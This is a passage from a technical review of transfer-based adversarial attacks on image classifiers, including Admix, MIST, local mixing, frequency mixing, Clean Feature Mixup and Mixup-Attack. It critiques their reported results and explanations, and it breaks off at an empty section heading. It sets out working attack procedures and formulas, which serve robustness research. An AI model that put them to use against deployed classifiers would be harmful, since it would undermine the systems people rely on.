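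Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment with each of the four ordinary networks as the surrogate. Admix beat SIM in all 24 combinations of surrogate and victim, by 1.9 to 13.6 points. With 1,000 images, chance could easily explain a single difference of 1.9 points, but not a lead in all 24 combinations.

Admix's advantage over SIM shrinks when the attacker adds other common transformations, such as DIM, which randomly resizes and pads the image before each gradient calculation, and TIM, which smooths the gradient to imitate an average over shifted copies of the image. With both added, and Inception-v3 still the surrogate, success on Inception-v4 was 83.6% for SIM and 89.0% for Admix. Some shrinkage is inevitable as success rates approach 100%, but the advantage also shrinks when measured by the share of attacks that fail. Admix cut that share by 43% without the extra transformations (from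 30.6% to 17.4%) and by 33% with them (from 16.4% to 11.0%).

For their strongest test, Wang and colleagues kept both extra transformations, computed the attack on all four ordinary networks at once by combining their raw class scores, and tested it against nine further defences. Admix had an average success rate of 83.3%, compared with 79.9% for SIM, and did better against every defence. Its largest leads over SIM, 5.7 and 5.0 points, were against two versions of randomized smoothing, which adds random noise to the input to obtain a guarantee against sufficiently small perturbations.

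All these success rates were measured with perturbations of up to 16/255, four times the 4/255 that RobustBench allows on ImageNet. The same models may therefore fail less often under the usual test.

### How much comes from averaging more gradients

Wang and colleagues gave SIM and Admix the same five brightness levels and called the comparison fair, but Admix still requires more computation. MI-FGSM calculates one gradient per step, SIM five and Admix 15, which makes 10, 50 and 150 gradients per image over ten steps. The extra gradients increase running time and may also affect the results, since averaging can improve transfer by itself. *Structure Invariant Transformation for better Adversarial Transferability* (2023) suggests that the stronger attacks use so many copies because their transformed images differ more from the original, which makes single gradients unstable, and averaging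 removes some of the instability.

Yuan and colleagues measured the effect of using more copies in their own attack, which selects a combination of transformations for each image. When they increased the number of transformed copies per step from 5, as in SIM, to 15, as in Admix, the success rate rose from 95.8% to 98.5% on Inception-v4 and from 69.9% to 80.4% on the ens3 model. The second increase is larger than the difference between SIM and Admix on a model of the same kind. The result doesn't carry over directly to SIM, because SIM's transformations are fixed and theirs are random, but it shows that tripling the number of copies can produce a gain of this size without changing the transformation.

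There is also evidence that mixing helps when the number of gradients is the same, some of it from the original paper. Wang and colleagues varied the number of add-in images. With none, the attack is SIM. With one, it calculates five gradients per step, as SIM does, but it transferred better to all six victims. Using up to three add-in images improved transfer further. Beyond three, success on the ordinary networks tended to fall while success on the adversarially trained ones kept rising. If Admix worked only by averaging more gradients, a fourth or fifth add-in image should not have made it worse on any model.

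Yuan and colleagues also compared mixing alone with dimming alone, using five gradients per step for each. They ran Admix with five add-in images and no dimmed copies, and SIM with its five brightness levels. The surrogate was again Inception-v3, but they used a different set of images, so the success rates (in per cent) should only be compared within the table.

| Victim | MI-FGSM | Mixing only | Dimming only (SIM) |
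|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v4 | 52.2 | 69.5 | 84.5 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 50.6 | 66.5 | 81.3 |
| ResNet-101 | 37.4 | 55.3 | 68.0 |
| Inception-v3, ensemble-trained (ens3) | 15.6 | 27.5 | 37.5 |

Mixing in a second image improved on MI-FGSM by 12 to 18 points, and dimming improved on it by 22 to 32. When Yuan and colleagues trained a system to choose among 20 transformations, it chose dimming most often. The second image is the better-known part of Admix, but it seems to be less effective than dimming.

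The comparison with MI-FGSM doesn't show how much of the 12 to 18 points comes from the content of the add-in images. MI-FGSM has no randomness, so calculating its gradient five times at the same point would give the same answer each time. The right control would average gradients over five copies of the image, each with a simple random change such as noise. Wang and Yin (2023) also lack this control in *Rethinking Mixup for Improving the Adversarial Transferability*, where they found that Admix without dimming beat MI-FGSM by 5 to 11 points on seven other victims, including four vision transformers.

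Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly*, ran controls of this kind for three other attacks that average over altered copies of the image. Simple baselines with the same kinds of alteration and the same number of gradients, but without whatever was supposed to be new in each attack, did better than the attacks. Admix wasn't one of the three, but the result is a good reason to be suspicious of any attack that includes its own averaging.

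Li and colleagues also tested Admix with a single altered copy per step, and so without averaging within the step. They measured the victims' accuracy, averaged over ten surrogates, so a lower figure means a stronger attack. Their best attack combined random noise, dropping patches of the perturbation, resizing, shifting and a variant of momentum, and it left an accuracy of 42.42%. Adding dimming raised this to 43.12%, and adding Admix, which includes dimming, raised it to 44.11%. Mixing therefore made the attack slightly weaker. Li and colleagues suspect that mixing and dropping patches together distort the image too much. Another possibility is that mixing helps only when combined with averaging.

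Yun and colleagues compared Admix and SIM, each combined with DIM and TIM, on 12 ImageNet networks and found a much smaller advantage for Admix than the original paper reported. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, the average success rate was 80.6% for Admix and 81.8% for SIM. Across all surrogates, Admix's success rate was 2.4 points lower than SIM's on ordinary victims and 0.8 points higher on adversarially trained ones. Wang and colleagues evaluated Admix again alongside newer attacks in their 2026 benchmark.

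Liu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Frontend Response-Oriented Input Transformation for Transferable Adversarial Attacks*, propose comparing all such attacks with the same number of transformed copies per step. In their tests of other attacks, with between 10 and 101 copies, success generally rose with the number of copies, though much more for some attacks than for others. The 13-point gain on Inception-v4 did not come from a comparison with equal numbers of copies, so it reflects both mixing and ten additional gradients per step. The test with one add-in image makes it likely that mixing contributes to the gain, but how much is unknown, and it may add almost nothing when combined with other transformations.

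### Does mixing work by approaching a class boundary?

Wang and colleagues hypothesize that mixing helps because gradients from points near the boundary between classes give a more accurate direction for the attack. Mixing some of a dog image into a cat image moves it towards the dog class, and so closer to the boundary between the two.

Wang and colleagues tested the boundary hypothesis with CutMix, another augmentation from ordinary training, which replaces a patch of one image with a patch from another. CutMix also adds content from another class, but it doesn't interpolate between the images, and they argue that it doesn't guarantee a move towards the boundary. When they used CutMix in the attack instead of the Admix blend, the attack transferred better than SIM to ordinary networks but worse to adversarially trained ones, and much worse than Admix to both. They conclude that content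 from other classes isn't always enough, and that the result validates the hypothesis.

The first half of that conclusion is sound, but the second half doesn't follow, because Wang and colleagues never measured how close either kind of image comes to a boundary. They could have done this by comparing the network's scores for the true class and the runner-up on both kinds of image. CutMix images may well come closer. In the linear example from the previous section, the cat has a score of 3, the add-in image has −1, and the boundary is at 0. If the score is a plain weighted sum of the pixels, the undimmed Admix blend scores $3 + 0.2 \times (-1) = 2.8$. If CutMix replaces a fifth of the pixels, and every pixel is equally likely to be replaced, the average score is $0.8 \times 3 + 0.2 \times (-1) = 2.2$. In this example CutMix, the supposed control, moves the score four times as far towards the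 boundary on average as Admix does.

CutMix also differs from Admix in ways unrelated to boundaries. The pasted patch hides part of the original, and hidden pixels have no effect on the loss, so their gradient is zero for that copy. The patch also has hard edges, and its content appears at full strength instead of the fifth used in Admix. Yun and colleagues later added various augmentations to the combination of SIM, DIM and TIM, which had an average success rate of 81.8% with Inception-v3 as the surrogate. CutMix lowered the rate to 54.0%, while two augmentations that also cover part of the image, but with a fixed value or random pixels, raised it to 84.1% and 84.9%. Hiding pixels is therefore probably not why CutMix fails. The full-strength piece of another picture is a more likely cause. This fits Wang and colleagues' first explanation for why ordinary mixup fails, that it uses too much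 of the add-in image, at least as well as it fits the boundary hypothesis.

The best value of $\eta$ is hard to interpret for the same reason. Transfer improved quickly as Wang and colleagues increased $\eta$ from 0, and peaked at about $\eta = 0.2$. If only closeness to the boundary mattered, adding more of the other class should have kept improving transfer beyond that point. Perhaps too much of the second image spoils the gradient, but then closeness to the boundary does not explain the location of the peak on its own.

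Yun and colleagues offer an explanation based on smoother gradients rather than boundaries. A surrogate's gradient can change abruptly over short distances, and many of these changes are peculiar to that one network. Averaging over randomly altered inputs smooths them out. For Gaussian noise of variance 1, they prove that if the length of the gradient never exceeds $I$, the averaged gradient changes by at most $I\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about $0.8I$, per unit of distance. Wider noise lowers this limit. They extend the proof to any additive noise whose distribution has no sharp jumps. In Admix, the random term $\eta x'$ replaces the noise. It is unclear whether real photographs meet the condition on the distribution, and Yun and colleagues say they can't verify it for every augmentation they use, although they observed smoother gradients in practice. Wang and Yin's explanation does involve boundaries,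 but the target is places where the boundaries of several classes meet.

Using add-in images from the same class as the image under attack would test the smoothing account against the boundary hypothesis. Mixing a second cat into a cat image shouldn't move it towards the dog class, so the boundary hypothesis predicts that this would help the attack little. Under the smoothing account, it should help about as much as mixing in a dog. Wang and colleagues drew all their add-in images from other classes, so they did not run this test.

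## Later ways of mixing: shared gradients, patches, frequencies and internal features

Like Admix, later attacks use mixing only to produce gradients, but they change what the attacker mixes. MIST blends two whole images, treating both equally, local mixing blends rectangular patches, Mixed-Frequency Inputs exchanges only fine detail, and Clean Feature Mixup mixes the surrogate's internal features instead of pixels. Some experiments with these attacks also mix an image with versions of itself, which is close to the same-class test missing from the work on Admix.

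### MIST: equal blends with separate gradients

Wang and Yin consider Admix too cautious. It adds only a fifth of the add-in image to keep the gradient accurate, and they argue that this limits how much the attack can gain from other classes. Their attack, MIST (Mixing the Image but Separating the gradienT), goes back to the ordinary mixup blend:

$$\tilde{x} = \lambda x_1 + (1-\lambda)\bar{x}_2 .$$

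Here $\lambda$ lies between 0.2 and 0.8, and $\bar{x}_2$ is the second image after a random shift. MIST attacks both images at once. With a mixup label, the loss has one term for each image's class. MIST separates the terms, so that each image receives only the gradient for its own class:

$$g_1 = \nabla_{\tilde{x}}\big[\lambda L(f(\tilde{x}), y_1)\big], \qquad g_2 = \nabla_{\tilde{x}}\big[(1-\lambda) L(f(\tilde{x}), y_2)\big].$$

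In the previous section's blend of a cat and a dog, the mixed label made the attack push the cat image further towards "cat". Under MIST, the cat's gradient lowers the cat score and raises the dog score, while the dog's gradient does the opposite. The attacker averages over 30 blends per step, and each blend needs one forward pass and two backward passes.

For either image taken alone, this is mixup with the original label. Wang and colleagues had already tested this in their work on Admix and found it weaker than Admix. MIST adds the random shift and averages over many blends. It also multiplies each gradient by the image's share of the blend, so a blend with 80% of the image counts four times as much as one with 20% if their gradients were equally large before this weighting.

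Wang and Yin tested on 1,000 ImageNet images that all eight of their networks classify correctly, and used each network in turn as the surrogate. The average transfer success rate was 87.9% for MIST and 69.7% for Admix. They then added MIST's components one at a time, with an 18-layer ResNet as the surrogate. The table gives average success rates in per cent.

| Attack | Three convolutional victims | Four transformer victims |
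|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 72.0 | 30.8 |
| Admix without dimming | 81.9 | 37.1 |
| MIST without the shift | 95.4 | 54.2 |
| Full MIST | 98.7 | 72.0 |

Some of the 13 to 17 point gain from Admix to MIST without the shift probably comes from averaging over more blends, rather than from equal blending. Wang and Yin used three add-in images per step for Admix and 30 blends for MIST. They also found that MIST's success rate rises with the number of blends up to about 30.

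### Do transferable examples lie where boundaries meet?

Wang and Yin justify equal blending with a geometric argument. They propose that adversarial images transfer best when they lie where the boundaries of several wrong classes meet. Two networks may place the boundary of the true class differently, but neither is likely to assign the true class to a point surrounded by wrong classes.

This could be right if the victim network differs a lot from the surrogate, but if it differs only a little, a big lead for one wrong class is better than being near several. Suppose that, on the surrogate, image A gives one wrong class a lead of 4 over the true class, while image B gives two wrong classes a lead of 2.5 each. On the victim, each lead shrinks by 5 with a probability of 30%, independently of the other. Image A then fails to fool the victim 30% of the time, but image B fails only 9% of the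 time, because it must lose both leads. If the leads shrink by 3 instead, with the same probability, image A never fails and image B still fails 9% of the time.

Wang and Yin's direct evidence comes from a toy problem with two-dimensional data, three classes and two linear models. They plotted the paths of several attacks and found that Admix ended closer to the boundary between the two wrong classes than MI-FGSM did, and that MIST ended closer still. They assume that large networks behave similarly near an image. They could have checked this by comparing the two highest wrong-class scores for their finished ImageNet examples, which should be nearly equal if the examples lie where two wrong classes meet.

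Their own test of the blending weights is evidence against the hypothesis. They varied the range of $\lambda$ and left out the random shift.

| Range of $\lambda$ | Convolutional victims | Transformer victims |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 93.2% | 49.5% |
| 0.1 to 0.9 | 94.8% | 53.0% |
| 0.2 to 0.8 | 95.4% | 54.2% |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 94.9% | 54.3% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 93.4% | 51.2% |
| always 0.5 | 91.8% | 47.2% |

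Blends with exactly half of each image did worst, though they should have done best if equal representation of the two classes were what mattered. The average share of the second image is one half in every row, so the rows differ only in how much the share varies. Wang and Yin attribute the fall at the bottom of the table to a loss of diversity.

The effect of the random shift also supports the diversity explanation. The shift raised attack success on the four transformers by 15 to 20 points, about as much as switching from Admix to equal blending. Moving a dog picture sideways doesn't change its class, so there is no obvious reason why it should bring the blend closer to a point where class boundaries meet.

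### Mixing patches

Blending whole images can obscure the object under attack. Local mixing blends only a rectangular region and leaves the rest as it was. Liu and Lyu (2024), in *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Examples via Local Mixup*, use it in an attack called IDAA, which aims for a particular wrong class. At each step the attacker makes ten copies of the current image and alters them with flips, rotations, distortions and similar transformations. The attacker then pairs the copies at random, picks a region $R_1$ in one and a region $R_2$ of the same size in the other, and replaces the first with

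$$R_1' = \lambda R_1 + (1-\lambda) R_2 .$$

The standard setting uses regions that cover 70% of the image and repeats the mixing three times. Both regions come from the same image, so the mix contains nothing from another class. Liu and Lyu want more varied inputs than transformations alone provide.

IDAA also lets the step size differ between parts of the image. It expresses the perturbation through a tanh function, whose limited range keeps the change to every pixel within the budget without clipping. Its loss has a term that pushes the image away from its true class, as well as the usual term that pulls it towards the target.

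With a 50-layer ResNet as the surrogate, IDAA fooled a DenseNet-121 on 90.8% of images and made it predict the attacker's chosen class on 42.5%. The best earlier attack in the comparison, which applies different transformations to different blocks of the image, reached 76.6% and 34.9%. Very little of the gap in fooling rate comes from mixing, since IDAA still fooled the DenseNet on 89.4% of images without local mixing. Without the push away from the true class, the rate fell to 78.7%, about two points above the earlier attack.

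Local mixing did more to help attacks reach the chosen class. One round raised the targeted success rate from 39.3% without mixing to 43.3% on the DenseNet, and by 3 and 14 points on two other surrogate-victim pairs. Six rounds gave a lower rate than one on all three pairs, with 37.9% on the DenseNet. Restricting the mixing to part of the image seems unimportant, since regions that covered the whole image worked about as well as those that covered 70% of it, and slightly better on one pair.

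Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Transferrable Adversarial Examples via Local Mixing and Logits Optimization*, apply local mixing to satellite and aerial photographs of ships and aircraft, and mix different pictures. They alter each image in a batch with a random transformation to get a set $S_1$, shuffle a copy of the set to get $S_2$, and compute

$$\tilde{x}_i = R_i \odot \big(\eta S_1[i] + (1-\eta) S_2[i]\big) + (1-R_i) \odot S_1[i].$$

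The mask $R_i$ is 1 inside a random rectangle and 0 elsewhere, $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel, and $\eta$ is 0.5. The method averages the gradient over 25 such mixtures per step. It also replaces the cross-entropy loss with one that lowers the true class's logit (its raw score), and adds a term that favours smooth perturbations.

In the comparison Liu and colleagues emphasise, their attack, computed on a 34-layer ResNet, succeeded on average 90.4% of the time against other aircraft classifiers, compared with 52.0% for Admix, at a similar running time. The 38-point difference reflects both the new mixing and their other changes, which their ablation separates. The table gives averages over three victims, VGG-19, DenseNet-121 and Inception-ResNet-v2, again with the 34-layer ResNet as the surrogate.

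| Attack | Ships | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Admix | 67.9% | 48.9% |
| New losses, no mixing or transformations | 83.7% | 80.1% |
| New losses with Admix | 86.3% | 81.4% |
| New losses with local mixing | 87.8% | 86.8% |

With the same losses, local mixing beat Admix by 1.5 points on ships and 5.4 on aircraft. These small leads may come partly from the random transformations, which the Admix version did not use. Even without mixing, the attack beat ordinary Admix by 16 points on ships and 31 on aircraft. Some of the aircraft lead may not be due to the attack, because Liu and colleagues reran earlier attacks on ships but took the aircraft results for those attacks from another paper.

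The losses clearly matter, though not necessarily because cross-entropy gradients shrink as the attack proceeds, as Liu and colleagues say. That shrinking is a problem for targeted attacks, where the probability of the desired class approaches 1. In an untargeted attack, the derivative of the loss with respect to the true class's score is $p_y - 1$, where $p_y$ is the predicted probability of that class. This is close to 0 at the start, when the network is confident, and approaches −1 as the attack succeeds.

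### Mixing only fine detail

In *Enhancing Transferability of Adversarial Examples Through Mixed-Frequency Inputs*, Qian, Chen and colleagues (2024) also fault Admix for leaving the fine detail of the attacked image in place. They suspect that an attack will overfit the surrogate if it relies on the link between this detail and the class, so their method breaks that link before each gradient calculation.

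A Fourier transform $F$ splits the image into low frequencies $F_l$, those within a radius $r$ of the centre of the spectrum, and high frequencies $F_h$. The hard version of Mixed-Frequency Inputs replaces all the high frequencies with those of an add-in image $x'$ and adds Gaussian noise $\xi$:

$$\mathrm{HMFI}(x) = F^{-1}\big(F_l(x) + F_h(x')\big) + \xi .$$

The soft version replaces only a random share $\lambda$ of them:

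$$\mathrm{SMFI}(x) = F^{-1}\big(F_l(x) + (1-\lambda)F_h(x) + \lambda F_h(x')\big) + \xi .$$

With the chosen radius of 100 and an image 299 pixels wide, the exchange affects about 65% of the frequencies. Unlike F-mixup, the method makes this exchange only to calculate the gradient.

This comparison with Admix is fairer than MIST's because Qian and colleagues keep Admix's three add-in images and five brightness levels, so both methods compute 15 gradients per step. Both the hard and soft versions beat Admix on every victim model, both ordinary and adversarially trained. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, the success rate on a 50-layer ResNet was 80.7% for the hard version, 82.4% for the soft version and 40.3% for MI-FGSM.

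In the ablation, the add-in image's fine detail mainly improved transfer to ordinary networks, while the noise mainly improved transfer to adversarially trained ones. Qian and colleagues use the noise as a replacement for the add-in image's low frequencies that takes little compute, mistakenly reasoning that Gaussian noise has most of its energy there. Noise drawn independently for each pixel has, on average, the same energy at every frequency. The noise more likely helps by smoothing the gradient, as in Yun and colleagues' explanation of Admix. It is also strong, with a standard deviation of 32 pixel levels, twice the perturbation budget. Ordinary Admix has no such noise, so its deficit can't all be due to the way it mixes frequencies.

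Another result counts against the overfitting argument. The soft version has a parameter that limits how much of the original detail it can replace. If that detail were the main cause of overfitting, replacing more of it should help, but changing the limit made little difference.

Other successors of Admix change different parts of the procedure. SIM dims an image, which moves it along a straight path towards black, and the Path-Augmented Method (2023) builds on this by adding paths towards other images. US-MM (2023) spaces the brightness levels evenly and uses the add-in image as a mask instead of adding it to the original. According to Qian and colleagues, Remix combines images from other classes with gradients saved from earlier steps.

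### Mixing inside the network

Targeted attacks transfer much less well than untargeted ones, because one particular wrong class has to beat all the others on the victim. Byun, Kwon and colleagues (2023), in *Introducing Competition to Boost the Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples*, argue that such attacks often rely on a few features to which the surrogate is especially sensitive. A victim that responds weakly to those features won't choose the target class. Their method, Clean Feature Mixup, disturbs the features during the attack so that the perturbation has to use more of them:

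1. Run a batch of unperturbed images through the surrogate once and store the outputs of its deeper convolutional layers and its fully connected layers.
2. At each attack step, run the current images through the surrogate. Each of the chosen layers mixes stored features into its output with a probability of 10%.
3. Where a layer mixes, replace the features $f_i$ of image $i$ with

$$f_i' = (1-\alpha_i) \odot f_i + \alpha_i \odot f^{c}_{s_i},$$

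   where $f^{c}_{s_i}$ are the stored features of a randomly chosen image in the batch, possibly image $i$ itself. The share $\alpha_i$ is a random number between 0 and 0.75, drawn separately for each channel, meaning each of the layer's feature maps.
4. Compute the gradient that raises the target class's raw score, and update the image.

Byun and colleagues describe this as competition. An image's own stored features pull the surrogate's prediction back towards the true class, and another image's features pull it towards a different wrong class. The perturbation must produce the target class despite both.

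The competition works through the network's activation functions. Suppose the perturbation raises a unit from −1 to 1, and the next layer sets negative values to zero. Without mixing, the unit is on. If $\alpha$ is 0.6 and the stored value is −1, the mixed value is $0.4 \times 1 + 0.6 \times (-1) = -0.2$, so the unit is off and passes back no gradient. In that iteration, the attack can improve its result only through other units. To keep this unit on for every possible $\alpha$, the perturbation would have to raise it above 3.

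Mixing in the last layer does not create this competition. That layer outputs the class scores, and the attack maximises the target's score, not its lead over other classes, so the stored scores are constants that vanish from the gradient. The factor $1-\alpha$ only rescales the gradient, and the momentum update cancels this by dividing by the gradient's size. Any benefit must therefore come from mixing in earlier layers.

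Byun and colleagues attacked 1,000 ImageNet-style images using 300 steps and a perturbation budget of 16/255. The *Appendix for Introducing Competition to Boost the Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples* includes results for Admix with and without its five brightness levels. Every attack in the table also uses momentum, gradient smoothing and RDI, which randomly enlarges and pads the image, then shrinks it to its original size. The success rates are averaged over nine victim models and exclude the surrogate, which the published averages include.

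| Attack | Gradients per step | Surrogate ResNet-50 | Surrogate Inception-v3 | Seconds per image (ResNet-50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RDI alone | 1 | 44.0% | 4.9% | 3.3 |
| Admix without dimming | 3 | 53.5% | 9.2% | 9.7 |
| Admix with five brightness levels | 15 | 63.7% | 10.3% | 49.2 |
| Clean Feature Mixup | 1 | 72.0% | 32.9% | 3.7 |

Because these attacks are targeted, an image that the victim already misclassified counts as a success only if the victim happened to choose the target class, so such images barely inflate the rates. The comparison also avoids the main weakness of the Admix and MIST experiments, because the gain can't come from averaging more gradients within a step. Clean Feature Mixup computes one gradient per step, the same as RDI alone, and runs 299 steps instead of 300 to offset the computation needed to store the features. It still gained 28 points on both surrogates.

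Byun and colleagues also tested CIFAR-10 classifiers trained with DVERGE, a defence that combines several networks and trains each to depend on different features. The targeted success rate was 14.9% for RDI alone, 18.4% for Admix without dimming and 59.3% for Clean Feature Mixup. If Clean Feature Mixup does make perturbations use more features, it should have a large advantage against this kind of classifier.

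The ablation used ten victims that are harder to fool and, as the surrogate, a 50-layer ResNet with light adversarial training.

| Features that the layers mix in | Average targeted success |
|---|---|
| None (RDI alone) | 41.0% |
| The image's own clean features | 55.7% |
| Current, perturbed features of other images | 59.2% |
| Clean features of randomly chosen images | 61.9% |

The figure for RDI alone is the average of the results for those ten victims. The same calculation gives 45.5% for Admix without dimming, although the paper's discussion gives 37.0%. Using 45.5% reduces the lead of own-feature mixing over Admix from 19 points to 10.

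### Which explanation fits the ablations?

The boundary hypothesis does not easily explain why mixing helps attacks that use only one picture. Mixing in an image's own clean features added about 15 points, and features from other images added only about 6 more. If mixing worked by approaching another class, the image's own features should have been useless or harmful, because they pull the surrogate back towards the true class. Local mixing in IDAA, which blends copies of a single picture, also improved targeted success. These two results are the closest substitutes for the missing same-class test of Admix, and both suggest that mixing can help without content from another class.

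The remaining 6 points could still be related to boundaries, but they could equally come from the greater variety of other images' features. Byun and colleagues could have distinguished these explanations by drawing the stored features from other images of the same class.

Input diversity explains more of the results, including why varying the blending weight works better than fixing it at one half, why shifting the add-in image helps so much, and why noise contributes to Mixed-Frequency Inputs. It also fits results from attacks that use no mixing. In the 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, averaging gradients over random points near the image raised MI-FGSM's average success rate from 38.3% to 52.7%.

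But "diversity" is a loose term, and more of it isn't always better. Six rounds of local mixing did worse than one, and the CutMix version of Admix did worse than Admix, although it probably altered the images more. An explanation based on diversity therefore has to include a limit on how much an image can be altered before the surrogate's gradient stops being useful for the original. Lin and colleagues measured something like this for SIM when they looked for transformations that leave the loss nearly unchanged. Researchers working on mixing have mostly found the limit by trying different settings, so they can't predict which alterations will help.

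Competition between classes is a more specific explanation, and the best evidence for it is the large gain from Clean Feature Mixup with one gradient per step. The comparison between clean and perturbed features fits this explanation less well. During the attack, the other images in the batch are also moving towards different target classes, so their perturbed features should compete more strongly than clean ones, but they did slightly worse. Random switching of units could also produce much of the benefit without any competition between classes, much as dropout stops a network from relying on a few units by turning off random ones during training. Mixing in features with the same range of values but no recognisable class would test this. If they worked as well as clean features, the content of the other images would hardly matter.

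## Mixup-Attack: imitating the features of a mixed image

Admix and its successors mix images or features during each gradient calculation. Xu and Ghamisi (2022), in *Universal Adversarial Examples in Remote Sensing*, instead mix the images beforehand and use the result as a target. Their Mixup-Attack perturbs an image to make its features in the surrogate's early layers more similar to those of the mixed image. They designed the attack for aerial and satellite photographs, but the method doesn't depend on that type of image.

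### Building the target

The attacker takes one training image from each of ten classes and averages them:

$$\tilde{x} = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} x_i .$$

The attack uses only the features of this mixture, so it needs no label. Xu and Ghamisi want an image that belongs to no particular class, so that it differs from any image being attacked. One of the ten images may belong to the attacked image's class, but it makes up only a tenth of the mixture.

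A variant called Mixcut-Attack stacks ten horizontal strips instead. The top strip comes from the top tenth of the first image, the next strip from the second tenth of the second image, and so on. In an image 256 pixels high, each strip has about 26 rows.

Averaging unrelated images removes most of their contrast, so the averaged target is a pale blur, while each strip of the Mixcut target keeps its full contrast. If pixel values vary independently with a standard deviation of 50 levels, the average of ten images has a standard deviation of $50/\sqrt{10}$, or about 16. Xu and Ghamisi expect mixing more images to work better because it brings in more classes, but they report success rates only for ten images.

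### The loss and the update

The features come from the surrogate's first pooling layer, which is early in the network and summarises small neighbourhoods of the image. Its output has many channels, each a grid of numbers that respond to a simple local pattern, such as an edge or a patch of colour. Let $a_j$ be one of these numbers for the attacked image, and $b_j$ the number in the same place for the mixed image. The feature term is

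$$L_{mix}(x) = -\sum_j a_j \log \frac{a_j}{b_j} .$$

The sum runs over all rows, columns and channels. Without the minus sign, the expression is the formula for the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another and equals zero when they are the same. Maximising $L_{mix}$ should therefore make the two sets of features match.

However, the outputs of a pooling layer aren't probabilities and needn't add up to 1, and Xu and Ghamisi don't mention rescaling them. Without rescaling, a perfect match doesn't maximise the term. Each feature contributes $-a_j\log(a_j/b_j)$, which peaks at $a_j = b_j/e$, or about 37% of $b_j$. If $b_j = 2$, the contribution is −2.77 at $a_j = 4$, 0 at $a_j = 2$ and 0.74 at $a_j = 0.74$. As written, the loss therefore pushes features well below their values in the mixed image. It also becomes infinite when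 a feature is zero in the mixed image and positive in the attacked one, so the code presumably adjusts the features. If it rescales them to add up to 1, a perfect match does maximise the term.

The feature term takes no account of what the network predicts, so the full loss adds the cross-entropy for the true label $y$:

$$L(x, y) = L_{mix}(x) + \beta L_{ce}(x, y).$$

The weight $\beta$ is 0.0005 for Mixup-Attack and 0.005 for Mixcut-Attack. The cross-entropy can still matter with such small weights. The feature term is a sum of 262,144 numbers for ResNet18 and a 256 by 256 pixel image, while the cross-entropy is a single number.

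The attack starts from the clean image and takes five steps. In each step, the attacker does the following:

1. Calculate the full loss for the current image $x_t$ and its gradient with respect to the pixels.
2. Add this gradient to the momentum $g_{t+1}$ as in MI-FGSM, with $\mu = 1$.

3. Rescale the momentum so that its largest entry has size 1, and move the image by the step size $\alpha$ in that direction:

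$$x_{t+1} = \mathrm{clip}\left(x_t + \alpha \frac{g_{t+1}}{\|g_{t+1}\|_\infty}\right).$$

The third step differs from that of MI-FGSM, which uses only the signs of the momentum. If the momentum at three pixels is 0.8, 0.2 and −0.04, and 0.8 is the largest entry, MI-FGSM changes them by $\alpha$, $\alpha$ and $-\alpha$. Mixup-Attack changes them by $\alpha$, $0.25\alpha$ and $-0.05\alpha$, so most pixels change much less than the budget allows. Xu and Ghamisi apply the same scaling to the attacks they compare with their own, so their version of FGSM is weaker than the usual one with the same budget.

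### Why early layers should transfer

An attack on the class scores uses gradients from every layer of the surrogate, including the later layers, where networks differ most. Early layers respond to simple local patterns, and Xu and Ghamisi observed that the first pooling layers of AlexNet, ResNet18 and DenseNet121 produce similar feature maps for the same picture. If a perturbation distorts the victim's early features in the same way as the surrogate's, the victim's later layers receive distorted features, whatever their architecture. *Distillation-Based Cross-Model Transferable Adversarial Attack for Remote Sensing Image Classification* (2025) makes the related argument that shallow features contain outlines and textures that different networks use, while changes to features specific to the surrogate make an attack overfit.

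This is plausible, but the evidence in the original paper is a visual comparison of a few feature maps. Xu and Ghamisi didn't repeat the attack on a deeper layer, which would have tested whether shallow features transfer better.

It's also unclear how much the surrogate network contributes at this depth. Each value in ResNet18's first pooling layer depends on a patch of only 11 by 11 pixels, so an image that matched the mixture's features everywhere would probably look much like the mixture. A simple control would leave out the surrogate and move every pixel towards the mixed image as far as the budget allows. If this fooled the victims equally often, the attack wouldn't need the features.

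### Results on aerial photographs

Xu and Ghamisi used two collections of aerial photographs, sorted by scene type. UCM has 2,100 images in 21 classes, such as harbour and golf course, and AID has 10,000 in 30 classes. Xu and Ghamisi trained the networks on half of each collection and attacked the other half. The surrogates were AlexNet, ResNet18, DenseNet121 and RegNetX-400MF. The victims were these four networks and five other convolutional networks.

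The comparison included five other attacks: FGSM, I-FGSM, Carlini and Wagner's attack (C&W), TPGD, and Jitter. C&W tries to give a wrong class the highest score, TPGD pushes the prediction away from the one for the clean image, and Jitter adds random noise to the network's outputs before calculating the loss.

With ResNet18 as the surrogate and Inception-v3 as the victim, the success rate on UCM was 70.9% for Mixup-Attack, 64.3% for Mixcut-Attack and 31.7% for I-FGSM. Xu and Ghamisi emphasise this pair, but it is unusually favourable to Mixup-Attack. The 39-point lead over I-FGSM is the largest on any of the eight victims they attacked from ResNet18, and on ResNet101 the lead was only 4 points. They also used this pair to choose $\beta$. The averages over all eight victims, leaving out the surrogate itself, are more representative (in per cent):

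| Surrogate | UCM: I-FGSM | UCM: Mixup-Attack | UCM: Mixcut-Attack | AID: I-FGSM | AID: Mixup-Attack | AID: Mixcut-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 26.1 | 44.1 | 46.9 | 48.0 | 69.7 | 72.9 |
| ResNet18 | 42.3 | 59.7 | 72.5 | 63.6 | 82.0 | 85.3 |
| DenseNet121 | 43.1 | 73.3 | 73.8 | 59.3 | 86.9 | 85.2 |
| RegNetX-400MF | 18.2 | 41.0 | 41.6 | 36.2 | 68.4 | 68.8 |

Mixup-Attack had a higher success rate than all five other attacks in each of the 64 transfer tests, by 1 to 48 percentage points. The success rates include images that the victim models misclassified without an attack, but these made up only 2% to 10% of the test images, too few to explain the average differences.

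Mixup-Attack does worse than I-FGSM on the surrogate model. With ResNet18 as both surrogate and target, it fooled the model on 83.3% of UCM images, compared with 100% for I-FGSM. Xu and Ghamisi attribute the lower rate to the feature term, which doesn't directly push the model toward a wrong prediction. Mixcut-Attack reached 97.1%, perhaps because it gives the cross-entropy term ten times as much weight as Mixup-Attack does.

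### How much the feature term adds

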